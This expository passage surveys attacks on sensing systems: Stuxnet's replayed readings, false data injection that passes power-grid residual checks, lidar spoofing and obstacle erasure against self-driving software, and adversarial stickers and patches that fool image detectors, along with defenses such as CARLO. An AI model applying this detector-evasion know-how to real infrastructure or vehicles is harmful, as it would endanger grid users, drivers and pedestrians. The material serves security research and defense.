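The attackers still needed true readings. According to Langner, Stuxnet closely monitored pressures and the condition of the centrifuges so that it could stop before catastrophic damage gave the attack away. The contractor whose thermometer also controlled the boiler had a similar problem, but Stuxnet solved it by keeping the real values and passing the recording to everyone else.

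### What analysts established by 2013

The replay became the best-known feature of Stuxnet, and many accounts attribute it to the wrong attack. Langner published the finding on 15 November 2010. In *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011), the Langner Group complains that the security company Symantec confirmed it three months later without giving credit. But the version Symantec had analyzed could not use the replay. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes that part of the code as unfinished, with a missing function that kept it from running. McDonald and colleagues, also at Symantec, did not describe the older version with the valve attack until 2013.

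The later version, from 2009 onwards, attacked the rotors' speed instead. About once a month it drove them a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again. It suspended the normal control program rather than replaying old readings. That program copied the current speed into the memory that the displays read, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, much as the office log fills its gaps with the last valid temperature. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so the frozen number would have looked right. Langner notes that experienced staff would have heard the change of speed in the hall if they had taken off their ear protectors.

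How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that a major problem affected at least 11 cascades, holding about 1,800 centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. But the report also puts normal breakage at up to ten per cent a year. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the 2009 problems could have had another cause. If Stuxnet was responsible, the timing fits the speed attack better than the replay. McDonald and colleagues infer from the change of method that the earlier version had not fully met its makers' goals. Neither Langner's analysis nor McDonald and colleagues' shows that the replay deceived anyone at Natanz.

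Langner argues that the attack's makers must have tested it on a working cascade with real uranium gas, and Symantec estimates that five to ten core developers may have needed six months, not counting support staff. Most of this effort went into reaching the controllers and learning how the plant worked. A control engineer at the plant would already have had much of that access and knowledge.

### Checking a grid against itself

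Replaying recorded readings suits a process that barely changes. In a power grid, demand rises and falls all day, so yesterday's readings would soon conflict with today's from the meters the attacker does not control. The attacker has to calculate false readings that fit the current readings from those meters.

Grid operators already look for readings that do not fit. Their control centres collect measurements of power flow from across the network and use them to estimate its state, a set of quantities from which all the flows follow. In the simplified model that engineers call the DC power flow model, the relation is

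z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x lists the n unknown state variables and e lists the meters' errors. H is a table of m rows and n columns that encodes how the lines connect and how easily each carries power. Since m is usually larger than n, some readings are redundant, and the computer picks the estimate x̂ that fits them best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the operator concludes that some readings are bad. The yacht's detector similarly compared a squared surprise with a threshold.

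Engineers designed this cross-check for faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked what happens when somebody chooses the errors deliberately. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and chooses them so that a = Hc for some list c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the state of the grid had really shifted by c. The estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

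(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones do too, however large c is. Similarly, a false drift on the yacht was mistaken for an ocean current.

### Three meters

Suppose two power lines, carrying flows A and B, join into one. A meter on each line and one on the joint line should read A, B and A + B. There are three meters and two unknown flows, so m = 3 and n = 2. The true flows are 30 and 50 megawatts (MW). For simplicity, the meters are exact and the computer gives their readings equal weight.

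| What the attacker changes | Readings (A, B, joint) | Estimated A and B | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30, 50, 80 | 30 and 50 | 0 |
| A by +6 | 36, 50, 80 | 34 and 48 | 3.5 |
| A and joint by +6 | 36, 50, 86 | 36 and 50 | 0 |
| A by +6, B by −6 | 36, 44, 80 | 36 and 44 | 0 |

If the attacker alters one meter, the readings no longer add up. The best-fitting estimate differs from each reading by 2 MW, which gives a residual of √(2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.5. If meters normally err by about 1 MW and the operator accepts one false alarm in a hundred tests, the threshold is about 2.6, so the alarm goes off. The alarm does not show which meter was altered, because the estimate differs from all three readings by the same amount. If the attacker alters the meters on A and the joint line together, the readings add up and the operator believes that line A carries 36 MW. The attacker can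 also keep the readings consistent without altering the joint meter, by adding 6 MW to A's reading and subtracting 6 MW from B's.

An attacker can also falsify a reading slightly without exceeding the threshold. Raising A alone by 3 MW gives a residual of about 1.7, which passes, and moves the estimate of A by 2 MW. In a fuller journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call this use of the tolerated error a generalised attack and show that it can work where an exact attack is impossible.

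### How many meters an attacker needs

If the attacker controls k meters, an undetectable change always exists when

k > m − n

The right-hand side is the number of meters beyond the n needed to determine the state. An attacker who controls more than that leaves fewer than n untampered readings. These can't determine the whole state, so some shift in it would leave them all unchanged. In the example, m − n is 1, so controlling any two meters is enough.

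Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the junctions where lines meet. The largest has 1,122 meters and about 300 state variables, so an attacker would need to control more than 820 meters, nearly three quarters of them, to meet the condition that guarantees success. But an attacker with a random 30 per cent of the meters still found an undetectable change in about 60 per cent of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10 per cent on the 118-bus grid.

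An attacker who could choose which meters to tamper with needed only four on each of the five grids. Four are enough when a bus is connected to the rest of the grid by a single line, because its state affects only four readings: the power fed into the grid at each end of the line and the flow measured at each end. Changing all four consistently misstates conditions at that bus without affecting the other readings.

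An attacker must control more meters to target a particular part of the grid. In the 300-bus grid, introducing a chosen error into one specific state variable typically required about ten meters, and never more than 27 if the attacker did not mind disturbing the other estimates. Introducing errors into ten variables at once took up to 140 meters. The computer found each set of false readings within seconds, so calculation is a negligible part of the effort.

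The simulations used the DC model, which leaves out part of the physics, and Liu and colleagues concede that this may limit the attack's effect on large grids. The fuller AC model is nonlinear. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the undetectable change in that model as a = h(ŝ + c) − h(ŝ), where h stands for the grid's equations and ŝ for its estimated state at that moment. The attacker needs a map of the grid in either model, but in the AC model he also needs to know the grid's current condition.

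### Protecting a well-chosen subset

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Basic measurements are enough to determine the state, so any shift c changes at least one of them. If the attacker can't alter any of them, every shift he tries makes the readings inconsistent. In the three-meter example, any two meters form such a set. If the operator protects only the joint meter, the attacker can still move 6 MW from B to A in the readings without being detected.

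The operator can defend the 300-bus grid by protecting a basic set of about 300 meters, a little over a quarter of the total, although an attacker who can choose any meters needs to compromise only four. The same work also proposes verifying some of the state variables independently, which lets the operator protect fewer meters.

Protecting meters against outsiders would not stop a grid company from reporting false readings to a regulator. Like the fishing skipper, the company would control all the instruments, and because it knows H, it could pass the residual test with any false readings that satisfied the equations.

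### What the attacker has to know

Liu and colleagues say their attack has strong requirements. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker must also alter meters, many of them inside guarded substations, or intercept their readings before they are used in the estimate. Experienced operators might still notice that something was wrong.

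Later research has tried to design attacks that don't require a map of the grid. Honest readings obey the grid's equations, so an attacker can partly infer the equations from the readings. Anyone who watched the three meters for a day would see that the third always equals the sum of the other two, without knowing how the lines connect. Attacks built from such observations are called "blind". *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) considers them the most realistic threat to modern grids, because grid data is well protected. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Serpedin and Takiddin, 2026) likewise argues that earlier studies can overstate what an attacker knows. Its attacker has no internal data on the grid and can alter only some of the sensors, so his changes must stay consistent with all the readings he cannot alter.

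The attack would do harm when operators act on the false information. For example, an operator might reroute power to relieve a line that was not overloaded, and overload another. Even a detected attack can do damage, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), because the operator may no longer be able to observe changes in parts of the grid.

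It is unclear whether anyone has carried out a calculated attack of this kind on a working grid. Liu and colleagues demonstrated theirs only in simulation, and in 2026 researchers were still debating how much a realistic attacker would know.

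## 2015 to 2023: False and missing obstacles in car lidar

An attacker can interfere with a self-driving car's lidar by shining a laser at it, whereas changing a power grid's readings requires access to the meters or their data links. Fooling the software that interprets the lidar's points is harder. By 2020 researchers could make that software mistake a few dozen false points for a car, and by 2022 they were deleting the points produced by real obstacles.

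### How a false point gets its distance

After firing a pulse, a lidar detects returning light only for a fixed time. The Velodyne VLP-16, the 16-row scanner used in most of these experiments, has a range of 100 m, so this time is 667 nanoseconds, which is how long light takes to travel 100 m and back. The scanner registers any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo, so an attacker's pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fired appears as a point 30 m away. A pulse that arrives 6.7 nanoseconds later puts the point one metre further back. The lidar takes the point's direction from the angle of its spinning head, so the false point normally lies on the line towards the attacker's laser.

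*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, which Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2015, describes a spoofing attack on an ibeo LUX 3 lidar. The lidar was in a laboratory, facing a wall one metre away. The team's device picked up the lidar's pulses and sent back delayed copies, which made false walls appear about 40, 50 and 70 m away. The lidar's tracking software labelled them "unknown big" and sometimes "car", but it tracked them poorly and gave one false wall three new identities in under half a second. The attack needed no knowledge of the lidar's internal workings, and the team said the hardware cost less than $60. They did not report a success rate.

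None of their false points appeared closer than 20 m. They attributed this to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, which they equated with 20 m. But lidar measures the light's round trip, so 64 nanoseconds corresponds to about 10 m of range, and the delay explains only half of the limit.

Before the conference, TechSpot reported that the method could fool cars from up to 330 feet (about 100 m). That matches the range Petit and colleagues give for their laser, but they did no range tests. They also expected a single light detector to miss many of the lidar's pulses, because neighbouring pulses would be nearly 1.5 m apart at 100 m.

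Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, identified a more basic weakness. If a spoofer can only place points beyond itself, the attacker is the nearest and most threatening object on the road. They avoided this problem by using the lidar's regular pulse timing. A spoofer that has detected one pulse can predict when the next will leave and time its own pulse to arrive just afterwards, before an echo could return from the spoofer's position. With their spoofer 12 m from a VLP-16 lidar, they made points appear between the two.

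### Why early attacks placed so few points

Shin and colleagues could never produce more than ten false points at once, all in a single row. A spinning lidar registers an attacker's pulses only during the small part of each turn when it faces the attacker. The VLP-16 accepted light from their laser over an angle of about 2°. At its finest setting the scanner takes a reading every 0.1°, or 20 readings over that angle, and their laser could recharge only fast enough to fire for every other one.

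The 2° receiving angle was a weakness in the design. In theory, 0.0048°, an angle about 400 times smaller, would be enough, because the lidar barely turns before its light returns. Narrowing the angle would limit the attacker further but also make the sensor less sensitive.

At 55 m, the braking distance from 60 mph, an object 2° wide would be 1.9 m across, about the width of a car. Shin and colleagues argued that a self-driving car would have no time to check whether the ten points were real and would have to brake or swerve at once. But they ran no detection software, so they had not shown that a car would mistake the points for an obstacle.

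Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Irvine, checked this in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They targeted Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. With a faster laser and a lens, they could place about 100 false points on a VLP-16, spread over all 16 rows and 8° of width. About 60 were stable.

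The researchers added the spoofed points to scans that Baidu had recorded on the road, but Apollo did not detect them as an obstacle. Shin and colleagues' original points also failed. The researchers then tried 100 directions around the car and 100 random shapes of 160 points each, but none produced an obstacle. Such small clusters do not look like a real car a few metres ahead, which fills a much wider angle and returns many more points.

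### Making sixty points read as a car

The researchers therefore stopped imitating a car and searched for arrangements of points that Apollo would mistake for one. Apollo first flattens the point cloud into an overhead map of 512 × 512 cells and stores eight numbers for each cell, such as the height of the highest point and the number of points. From this map, a neural network predicts several values for each cell, including o, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and p, the confidence of the detection. The software groups cells whose o is above 0.5 and reports the group as an obstacle if its average p is above 0.1.

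The search used a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to working:

L = Σ (1 − p · o) · w

The sum runs over all cells, and the weight w is largest where the attacker wants the false car. Making L small therefore means raising both scores there. The search could only move the whole set of points nearer or further away, rotate it around the lidar, or stretch its height, all of which a real spoofer could do.

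The optimiser lowered L in small steps, but it kept stopping in shallow dips because L was bumpy over short distances and nearly flat over long ones. The researchers therefore started it from many positions spread across the target area. This raised the average success rate over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9 to 43.3 per cent. With 60 points the rate reached about 75 per cent, which is the figure usually quoted.

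An attack counted as successful if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of the car. The test used 300 scans from one 30-second recording on local roads in Sunnyvale, California. The road scans came from a 64-row lidar, and the false points came from an indoor experiment with a 16-row model. The 75 per cent is therefore the share of recorded scans in which Apollo reported an obstacle based on points that the car's lidar had never received.

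An arrangement of spoofed points that worked on one scan usually kept working for the next 1.5 seconds as the car moved. With 60 points, it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of those later scans on average. Small errors in the laser's output had little effect on the attack.

Apollo's own processing also made the attack easier. Its overhead map discards much of the information about height, so Apollo sometimes counted points reflected from the road surface as part of the false car. In one case, 20 added points led Apollo to report an obstacle made of 283 points. The researchers suggested removing ground reflections before making the map.

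The researchers then fed successful scans to Apollo's simulator to see how the car would respond. A false car ahead made a moving vehicle stop from 43 km/h within a second, and kept a vehicle waiting at a red light from moving after the light turned green. The simulator doesn't model physics, so its car does exactly what the software plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, which is usually more than ordinary tyres can manage. The simulation therefore shows that the software would decide to brake hard, but not how quickly a real car would stop.

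### What detectors expect of a hidden car

Designing the attack required full access to Apollo's network, and the result was specific to that network. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made 20 optimised sets of points that fooled a newer version, Apollo 5.0. In a transfer attack, they then tried the same sets on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none worked.

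They also wanted to know why 60 points had been enough. A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15° of the lidar's view. But detectors also learn to recognise cars from only a few points, because they must detect cars that are partly hidden or far away. A car mostly hidden by a van returns points only from its visible corner, and a distant car returns few points because the beams spread apart with distance.

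Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors would still report a car when a fragment of its points was moved to the wrong place. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded scans and moved them to 5 to 8 m in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between to hide the rest of each car. All three detectors reported every fragment as a car, nearly always with confidence within 10 per cent of the original value. Moving the points of cars originally more than 30 m away gave the same result. All three detectors even reported a car when a fragment of only 38 points, less than 5° wide, was placed 6 m away.

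The detectors go wrong because they rely on local patterns. A van and a car partly hidden behind it are some distance apart, so a network can learn to complete the car from its visible corner without learning that the van must be there. Detectors are also designed to be insensitive to position, since they must recognize a car wherever it stands.

An attacker can use fragments of ordinary cars without knowing anything about the detector. Sun and colleagues took fragments from recordings or calculated them from a three-dimensional model of a car, and limited them to what their own laser could produce, at most 200 points within 10°. They added the fragments to about 15,000 scans from KITTI, a standard set of recorded road scenes. With more than 60 points, the attacks succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on all three detectors. Training PointPillars and PointRCNN for longer made them better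 at finding real cars but also easier to fool.

They tried the attack with a physical laser only in preliminary laboratory tests. The success rates again come from adding points to recorded data.

| Study | Lidar attacked | Where the false object appeared | False points | Software | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues | ibeo LUX 3 | 20 to 70 m away | Copies of a wall | The lidar's own tracker | Not reported |
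| Shin and colleagues | VLP-16 | Nearer than a spoofer 12 m away | Up to 10 | None | Not reported |
| *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | VLP-16 | 2 to 8 m ahead | About 60 stable | Apollo | About 75% with 60 points |
| Sun and colleagues | VLP-16 | 5 to 8 m ahead | Up to 200 | Apollo 5.0, PointPillars, PointRCNN | Over 80% with more than 60 points |

### Checking for beams that pass through

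The same physics offers a cross-check. A real car blocks the lidar's beams, so few points should lie behind it. Sun and colleagues count the points in the slice of view that contains the detected car and calculate

g = (points behind the car) / (all points in the slice)

If 2,000 beams cross the space where the car should be, a solid car stops nearly all of them, so g, the share that hit something further away, is close to 0. If the "car" is 60 false points and the other 1,940 beams all hit something further away, g is 0.97. Points from the road surface make real and false cars harder to tell apart, so the CARLO defence uses g only to decide clear cases. For doubtful ones, it uses a slower calculation of how much of the supposed car is empty space.

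CARLO cut the average success rate of spoofing attacks from about 80 to 5.5 per cent and took about 8.5 milliseconds per car. At most 0.5 per cent of the cars it rejected were real, and all of those were at least 40 m away. Retraining the detectors on examples of false cars was much less effective. On PointPillars the success rate fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent, and the detector got noticeably worse at finding the hardest real cars.

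A redesigned detector that also uses a view of the points from the lidar's position lowered the rate further, to about 2.3 per cent. In that view, a hidden car appears next to the van in front of it, and false points look unnaturally scattered.

Sun and colleagues also designed attacks against both defences, but these failed while staying within the limits of the laser. An attacker who could put a false point on every beam crossing the supposed car would leave no points behind it, so CARLO could not use such points to detect the attack. The defence therefore depends on a limit to how many false points an attacker can create, which researchers tested on newer lidars after 2023.

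### Erasing a real obstacle

CARLO starts from a car that the software has detected. It cannot help if a real car has disappeared from the point cloud.

Shin and colleagues had already made objects disappear from the VLP-16's output by shining a strong infrared light at it. A metal plate about 40 cm across vanished, along with everything else in that direction. This counts as jamming here because the light overloaded the receiver. When they shone the light at an angle, false points also appeared in other directions, probably because the lidar's curved cover bent or reflected it. A system could easily detect such an overload, but they found no function in the VLP-16 that would raise an alarm.

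Injected pulses can erase an object while the sensor appears to work normally. For each direction, the VLP-16 can report the strongest return, the last return, or both. A car 15 m ahead sends back an echo after 100 nanoseconds. If a brighter pulse arrives after 20 nanoseconds, a lidar in the strongest-return setting reports a point at 3 m and drops the car's echo. An attacker can easily outshine the echo, because a lidar has to detect faint reflections and the attacker's laser shines straight at it. In the last-return setting, the false pulse has to arrive after the real echo to replace it. The ibeo LUX 3 could record up to three echoes per pulse, so Petit and colleagues' false walls appeared as second and third echoes without replacing the real wall.

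Replacing the echo only moves the obstacle, and a car that detects something 3 m ahead will probably brake. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes how to remove the replacement too. The false pulses arrive so early that their points fall below a minimum distance from the lidar, and the system discards them. This filter is normally sensible, because something a few centimetres from the lidar is more likely to be part of the car than an obstacle on the road. But the real echo has already been replaced, so no point remains in that direction.

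Earlier work on hiding obstacles had mostly tried to make detectors worse at recognising them. According to *You Can't See Me*, nobody had explored whether a physical attack could remove all of a real obstacle's lidar points in realistic driving and change how the car drove. Improving the detector can't counter such a removal, because the detector receives no data about the obstacle.

To remove an obstacle, an attacker needs false points that cover all of it, though they need not resemble any object. A pedestrian half a metre wide, 10 m away, fills about 3° of the view, so the 8° that the Michigan laser reached in 2019 would be wide enough. A car 1.8 m wide at the same distance fills just over 10°, which is more than that laser covered.

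A false obstacle makes a car brake or refuse to move, which can injure passengers, cause a rear-end collision or block a junction. Missing a real obstacle is usually more dangerous, because the car may keep going and hit a pedestrian. A missing obstacle is also harder to notice, because a lidar gets no return from most of the sky, very dark surfaces or anything out of range, and driving software treats a missing return as empty space.

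An erased obstacle still blocks the beams, so the road behind it stays blank in the lidar data, and in principle software could look for a blank patch with nothing in front of it. A camera would also still show the pedestrian, but the software would then have to decide which sensor to trust. According to the 2019 study, combining sensors protects a car only if most of them are working correctly.

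### Aim, knowledge and moving cars

In the four injection studies, researchers pointed a laser at a stationary lidar, mostly indoors. They disagreed about how much these conditions mattered. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors, but thought it would be hard to synchronise with a passing car quickly enough. Shin and colleagues called aiming one of the main obstacles in practice but thought an attacker could get round it, for example by driving at the same speed as the victim or using a wider beam. The Michigan researchers were more cautious and wrote that, without road tests, it was difficult to show that anyone could aim precisely enough at a lidar on a moving car.

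They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the detection software, perhaps by reverse-engineering a copy. Sun and colleagues, whose own attack did not need this access, doubted the assumption because very few makers of self-driving cars publish their software. Any attacker still has to know when the lidar fires. Shin and colleagues argued that an attacker could learn this in advance by studying another car of the same model, since manufacturers fit identical sensors to thousands of cars.

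If the lidar slightly varies the interval between pulses, the spoofer can no longer predict the next one, and false points nearer than the spoofer become much harder to place. Petit and colleagues suggested that the lidar could also occasionally skip a pulse and keep listening, since an echo that arrives when nothing was sent probably comes from another laser. Neither measure needs a new kind of sensor, but according to the 2019 study, adding randomness makes the lidar more complex and reduces its performance.

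A laser would be much easier to aim at a lidar fixed above a loading bay than at one on a car. But if the lidar were there to check whether a contractor had cleared the bay, the contractor could use simpler methods than a laser timed to a few nanoseconds, such as stacking the pallets just outside the lidar's view.

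## 2016 to 2020: Stickers, patches and projected images that fool cameras

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used printed glasses, stickers, posters and projected light to make image-recognition software misidentify people and road signs or fail to detect people. The cameras recorded the altered scenes accurately, and the errors arose in the software. A colour printer may be enough for such an attack, whereas fooling a lidar takes a laser and timing to within billionths of a second. For much of this period, researchers disagreed about whether the effects would last once the camera moved.

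### Changing the picture instead of the network

To train an image classifier, a program calculates how the error on each labelled picture would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker with a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed and change the picture instead. He calculates how each pixel affects the score of the label he wants, and shifts every pixel slightly to raise that score. After enough rounds the classifier gives the wrong label, though the picture may look unchanged to a person. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

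Faint changes of this kind are easily lost in print. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the problem for face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. When they altered image files directly, they fooled the software every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel of the face. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as large as that change.

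They therefore made much stronger changes and confined them to the frames of a pair of glasses, which cover about 6.5 per cent of the picture and look normal on a face. The same pattern had to work on a set of photographs of the wearer, with the frames shifted and tilted a little each time, because glasses move on the nose. Neighbouring points had to have similar colours, because a camera blurs sharp contrasts, and a printer had to be able to reproduce those colours.

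Three of the researchers then wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print, and tested them on two networks they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, themselves included. To avoid recognition, a wearer only had to be mistaken for anyone else, which happened in 80 to 100 per cent of the photographs. The 80 per cent was for the only person who wore glasses in the ten-person network's training pictures. Printed frames of the ordinary size never worked for him, probably because that network had come to associate glasses with him, so he wore a larger pair.

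Impersonating a specific person was harder. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87 per cent of the photographs, and the other two in about 16 per cent. When the software required a minimum confidence to accept a match, both weak results fell to zero and one of the strong ones fell from 88 to 48 per cent. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues thought this realistic for a door camera inside a building, but conditions on a road are very different.

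### The objection from distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial pictures would fail against a moving car because its camera views a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Earlier researchers had photographed their printed pictures from close up and nearly straight on.

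Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, a widely used object detector (software that finds and labels objects in a scene). They altered 100 pictures of stop signs using three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints were small, these distances corresponded to a few metres from a real sign.

| Printed sign | YOLO found it at 0.5 m | YOLO found it at 1.5 m |
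|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a more elaborate search | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre the small-step method more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 m YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, because the fine pattern had blurred away. The patterns that the researchers designed against a separate sign classifier were coarser, and one of them worked better from 1.5 m than from 0.5 m. Each pattern worked only within a certain range, which a moving car would soon leave.

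They also printed larger signs, still smaller than a real one, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it as a stop sign in all the rest. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would therefore have recognised the sign.

The results are weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections to remove. Lu and colleagues conceded that their method was directed in large part at YOLO outputs unrelated to stop signs. They also calculated each alteration for a single view and did not try to make it work from several. They asked whether anyone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

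### Averaging over the conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called Expectation over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It optimises a deceptive pattern for the average over many randomly drawn views instead of a single view. To test it, they 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a standard classifier report a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was classified as one in 59 of 100 photographs.

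The turtle fooled a classifier from most directions, but the researchers knew the classifier's internals. Athalye and colleagues also found that patterns designed to work under a wider range of conditions generally have to change an object's appearance more, which makes them easier for people to notice.

The adversarial patch takes this trade to its end and gives up on being invisible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the scene with a conspicuous sticker that could go next to any object. The sticker is the pattern p̂ that solves

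p̂ = arg max E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here x is a photograph, l is a position in the photograph, and t is a change in the patch's size and rotation. A is the picture made by pasting the patch p into x at that position, with that change applied. Pr is the probability that the classifier gives this picture the wrong label ŷ, for example "toaster". E is the average over randomly drawn photographs, positions and changes, and "arg max" means the p that gives the highest average. At each step a program draws a new batch of cases, calculates how each point of the patch affects the average, and adjusts the colours to raise it.

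The logarithm penalizes complete failures heavily. Suppose there are four viewing conditions. Pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in three of them and 0.001 in the fourth, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in all four. A has the higher plain average, 0.74 against 0.6. But the average of the logarithms is −1.73 for A and −0.51 for B, so the search would choose B.

This is also why the pattern survives printing. A printer changes the colours, and a camera changes the size, angle and sharpness. If the search has already included similar variations, the photographed print is much like one more random draw. Patterns that depend on exact pixel values score poorly on average, so the search rejects them and favours bold shapes that tolerate small errors. Brown and colleagues varied only position, size and rotation, while Athalye and colleagues also included lighting, camera noise and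 the printer's colour errors. These variations only approximated real conditions, so Athalye and colleagues used the turtle and baseball to test whether the approximation was good enough.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five well-known image classifiers and tested it by pasting it at random places into photographs. It was far better at making the classifiers see a toaster than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. They then printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. One of the five classifiers had labelled the scene "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but with the patch there it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. They argue that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may show several things, so it learns to pick the most striking one, and that the patch is more striking to the network than any real object.

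An attacker using a printed patch does not need to know the scene in advance, and one person can design a patch that many others print. The attack depended more on knowing the software. The patch had to be larger to fool a classifier that had not been used to design it. It had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### Stop signs, classifiers and detectors

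Road signs were the obvious target because anyone can walk up to one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as "Speed Limit 45". They optimised the stickers using real photographs of signs, taken from different distances and in different light, and artificial variations. They shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

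The researchers defined the attack success rate as the share of pictures in which the classifier gave the label they wanted, counting only views in which it had read the unaltered sign correctly. With a stationary camera, at 15 combinations of distance and angle up to 40 feet (12 m), the rate was 100 per cent. The margin was sometimes thin, and in one position the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet (76 m) away and driving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The classifier misread the sign as intended in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames.

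This seemed to refute the objection from distance and angle, but the researchers had built the classifier themselves, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand before testing it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the stickered signs in the same photographs and videos about as well as they found real ones.

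Their explanation is that a classifier receives a picture that already consists mostly of a sign, while a detector has to find the sign first. The box the detector draws is usually a little off, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled, along with some of the background. Accurate cropping hides this difficulty because a sign that fills the frame looks much the same from 5 feet as from 40. The classifier also worked on pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change.

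Eykholt and colleagues later tried a more random crop, guaranteed only to include most of the sign. The rate at which their two classifiers gave the intended label fell to an average of 70 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, though both still mislabelled the sign in at least 90 per cent of cases. The earlier cropping had therefore accounted for only part of the attack's success.

Lu and colleagues also asked why a pattern would keep fooling a network across different views, which would be surprising if adversarial examples were rare accidents. One possible explanation is that training on many views of each object teaches a network to keep its answer when the view changes, even if that answer is wrong. They considered this unproven and thought close cropping was the simpler explanation.

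By December, both sides had shown that patterns could fool detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry altered images and physical objects to fool the same two detectors, although the changes had to be large. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt and several colleagues reported fooling YOLO with a printed sign and with stickers. Their *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that, indoors, YOLO missed a stop sign in 85.6 per cent of video frames when a poster covered it and in 85.0 per cent when it carried stickers. Outdoors, the figures fell to 72.5 and 63.5 per cent.

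Lu and colleagues were right about faint patterns designed for one view, and right that fooling a classifier did not prove a detector would fail. Their doubt that anything would fool a detector lasted about two months. Part of their objection still held, because the patterns that worked were easy to see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which attacked Faster R-CNN with altered stop signs, describes its changes as "overt" and says that a person would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign.

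### Hiding a person

Stop signs all look alike, which makes the attacker's job easier. People differ in clothes, build and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, looked for one pattern, about 40 cm square, that would hide anyone who held it in front of their body. They trained it on photographs of many different people by minimising

L = α · Lₙₚₛ + β · Lₜᵥ + Lₒᵦⱼ

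The first term is large when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the second when neighbouring points differ sharply. Both come from the work on glasses. The last term is YOLO's highest "objectness" score in the picture, which is its estimate of how likely a given spot is to contain any object. The constants α and β set how much printing quality matters relative to hiding the person.

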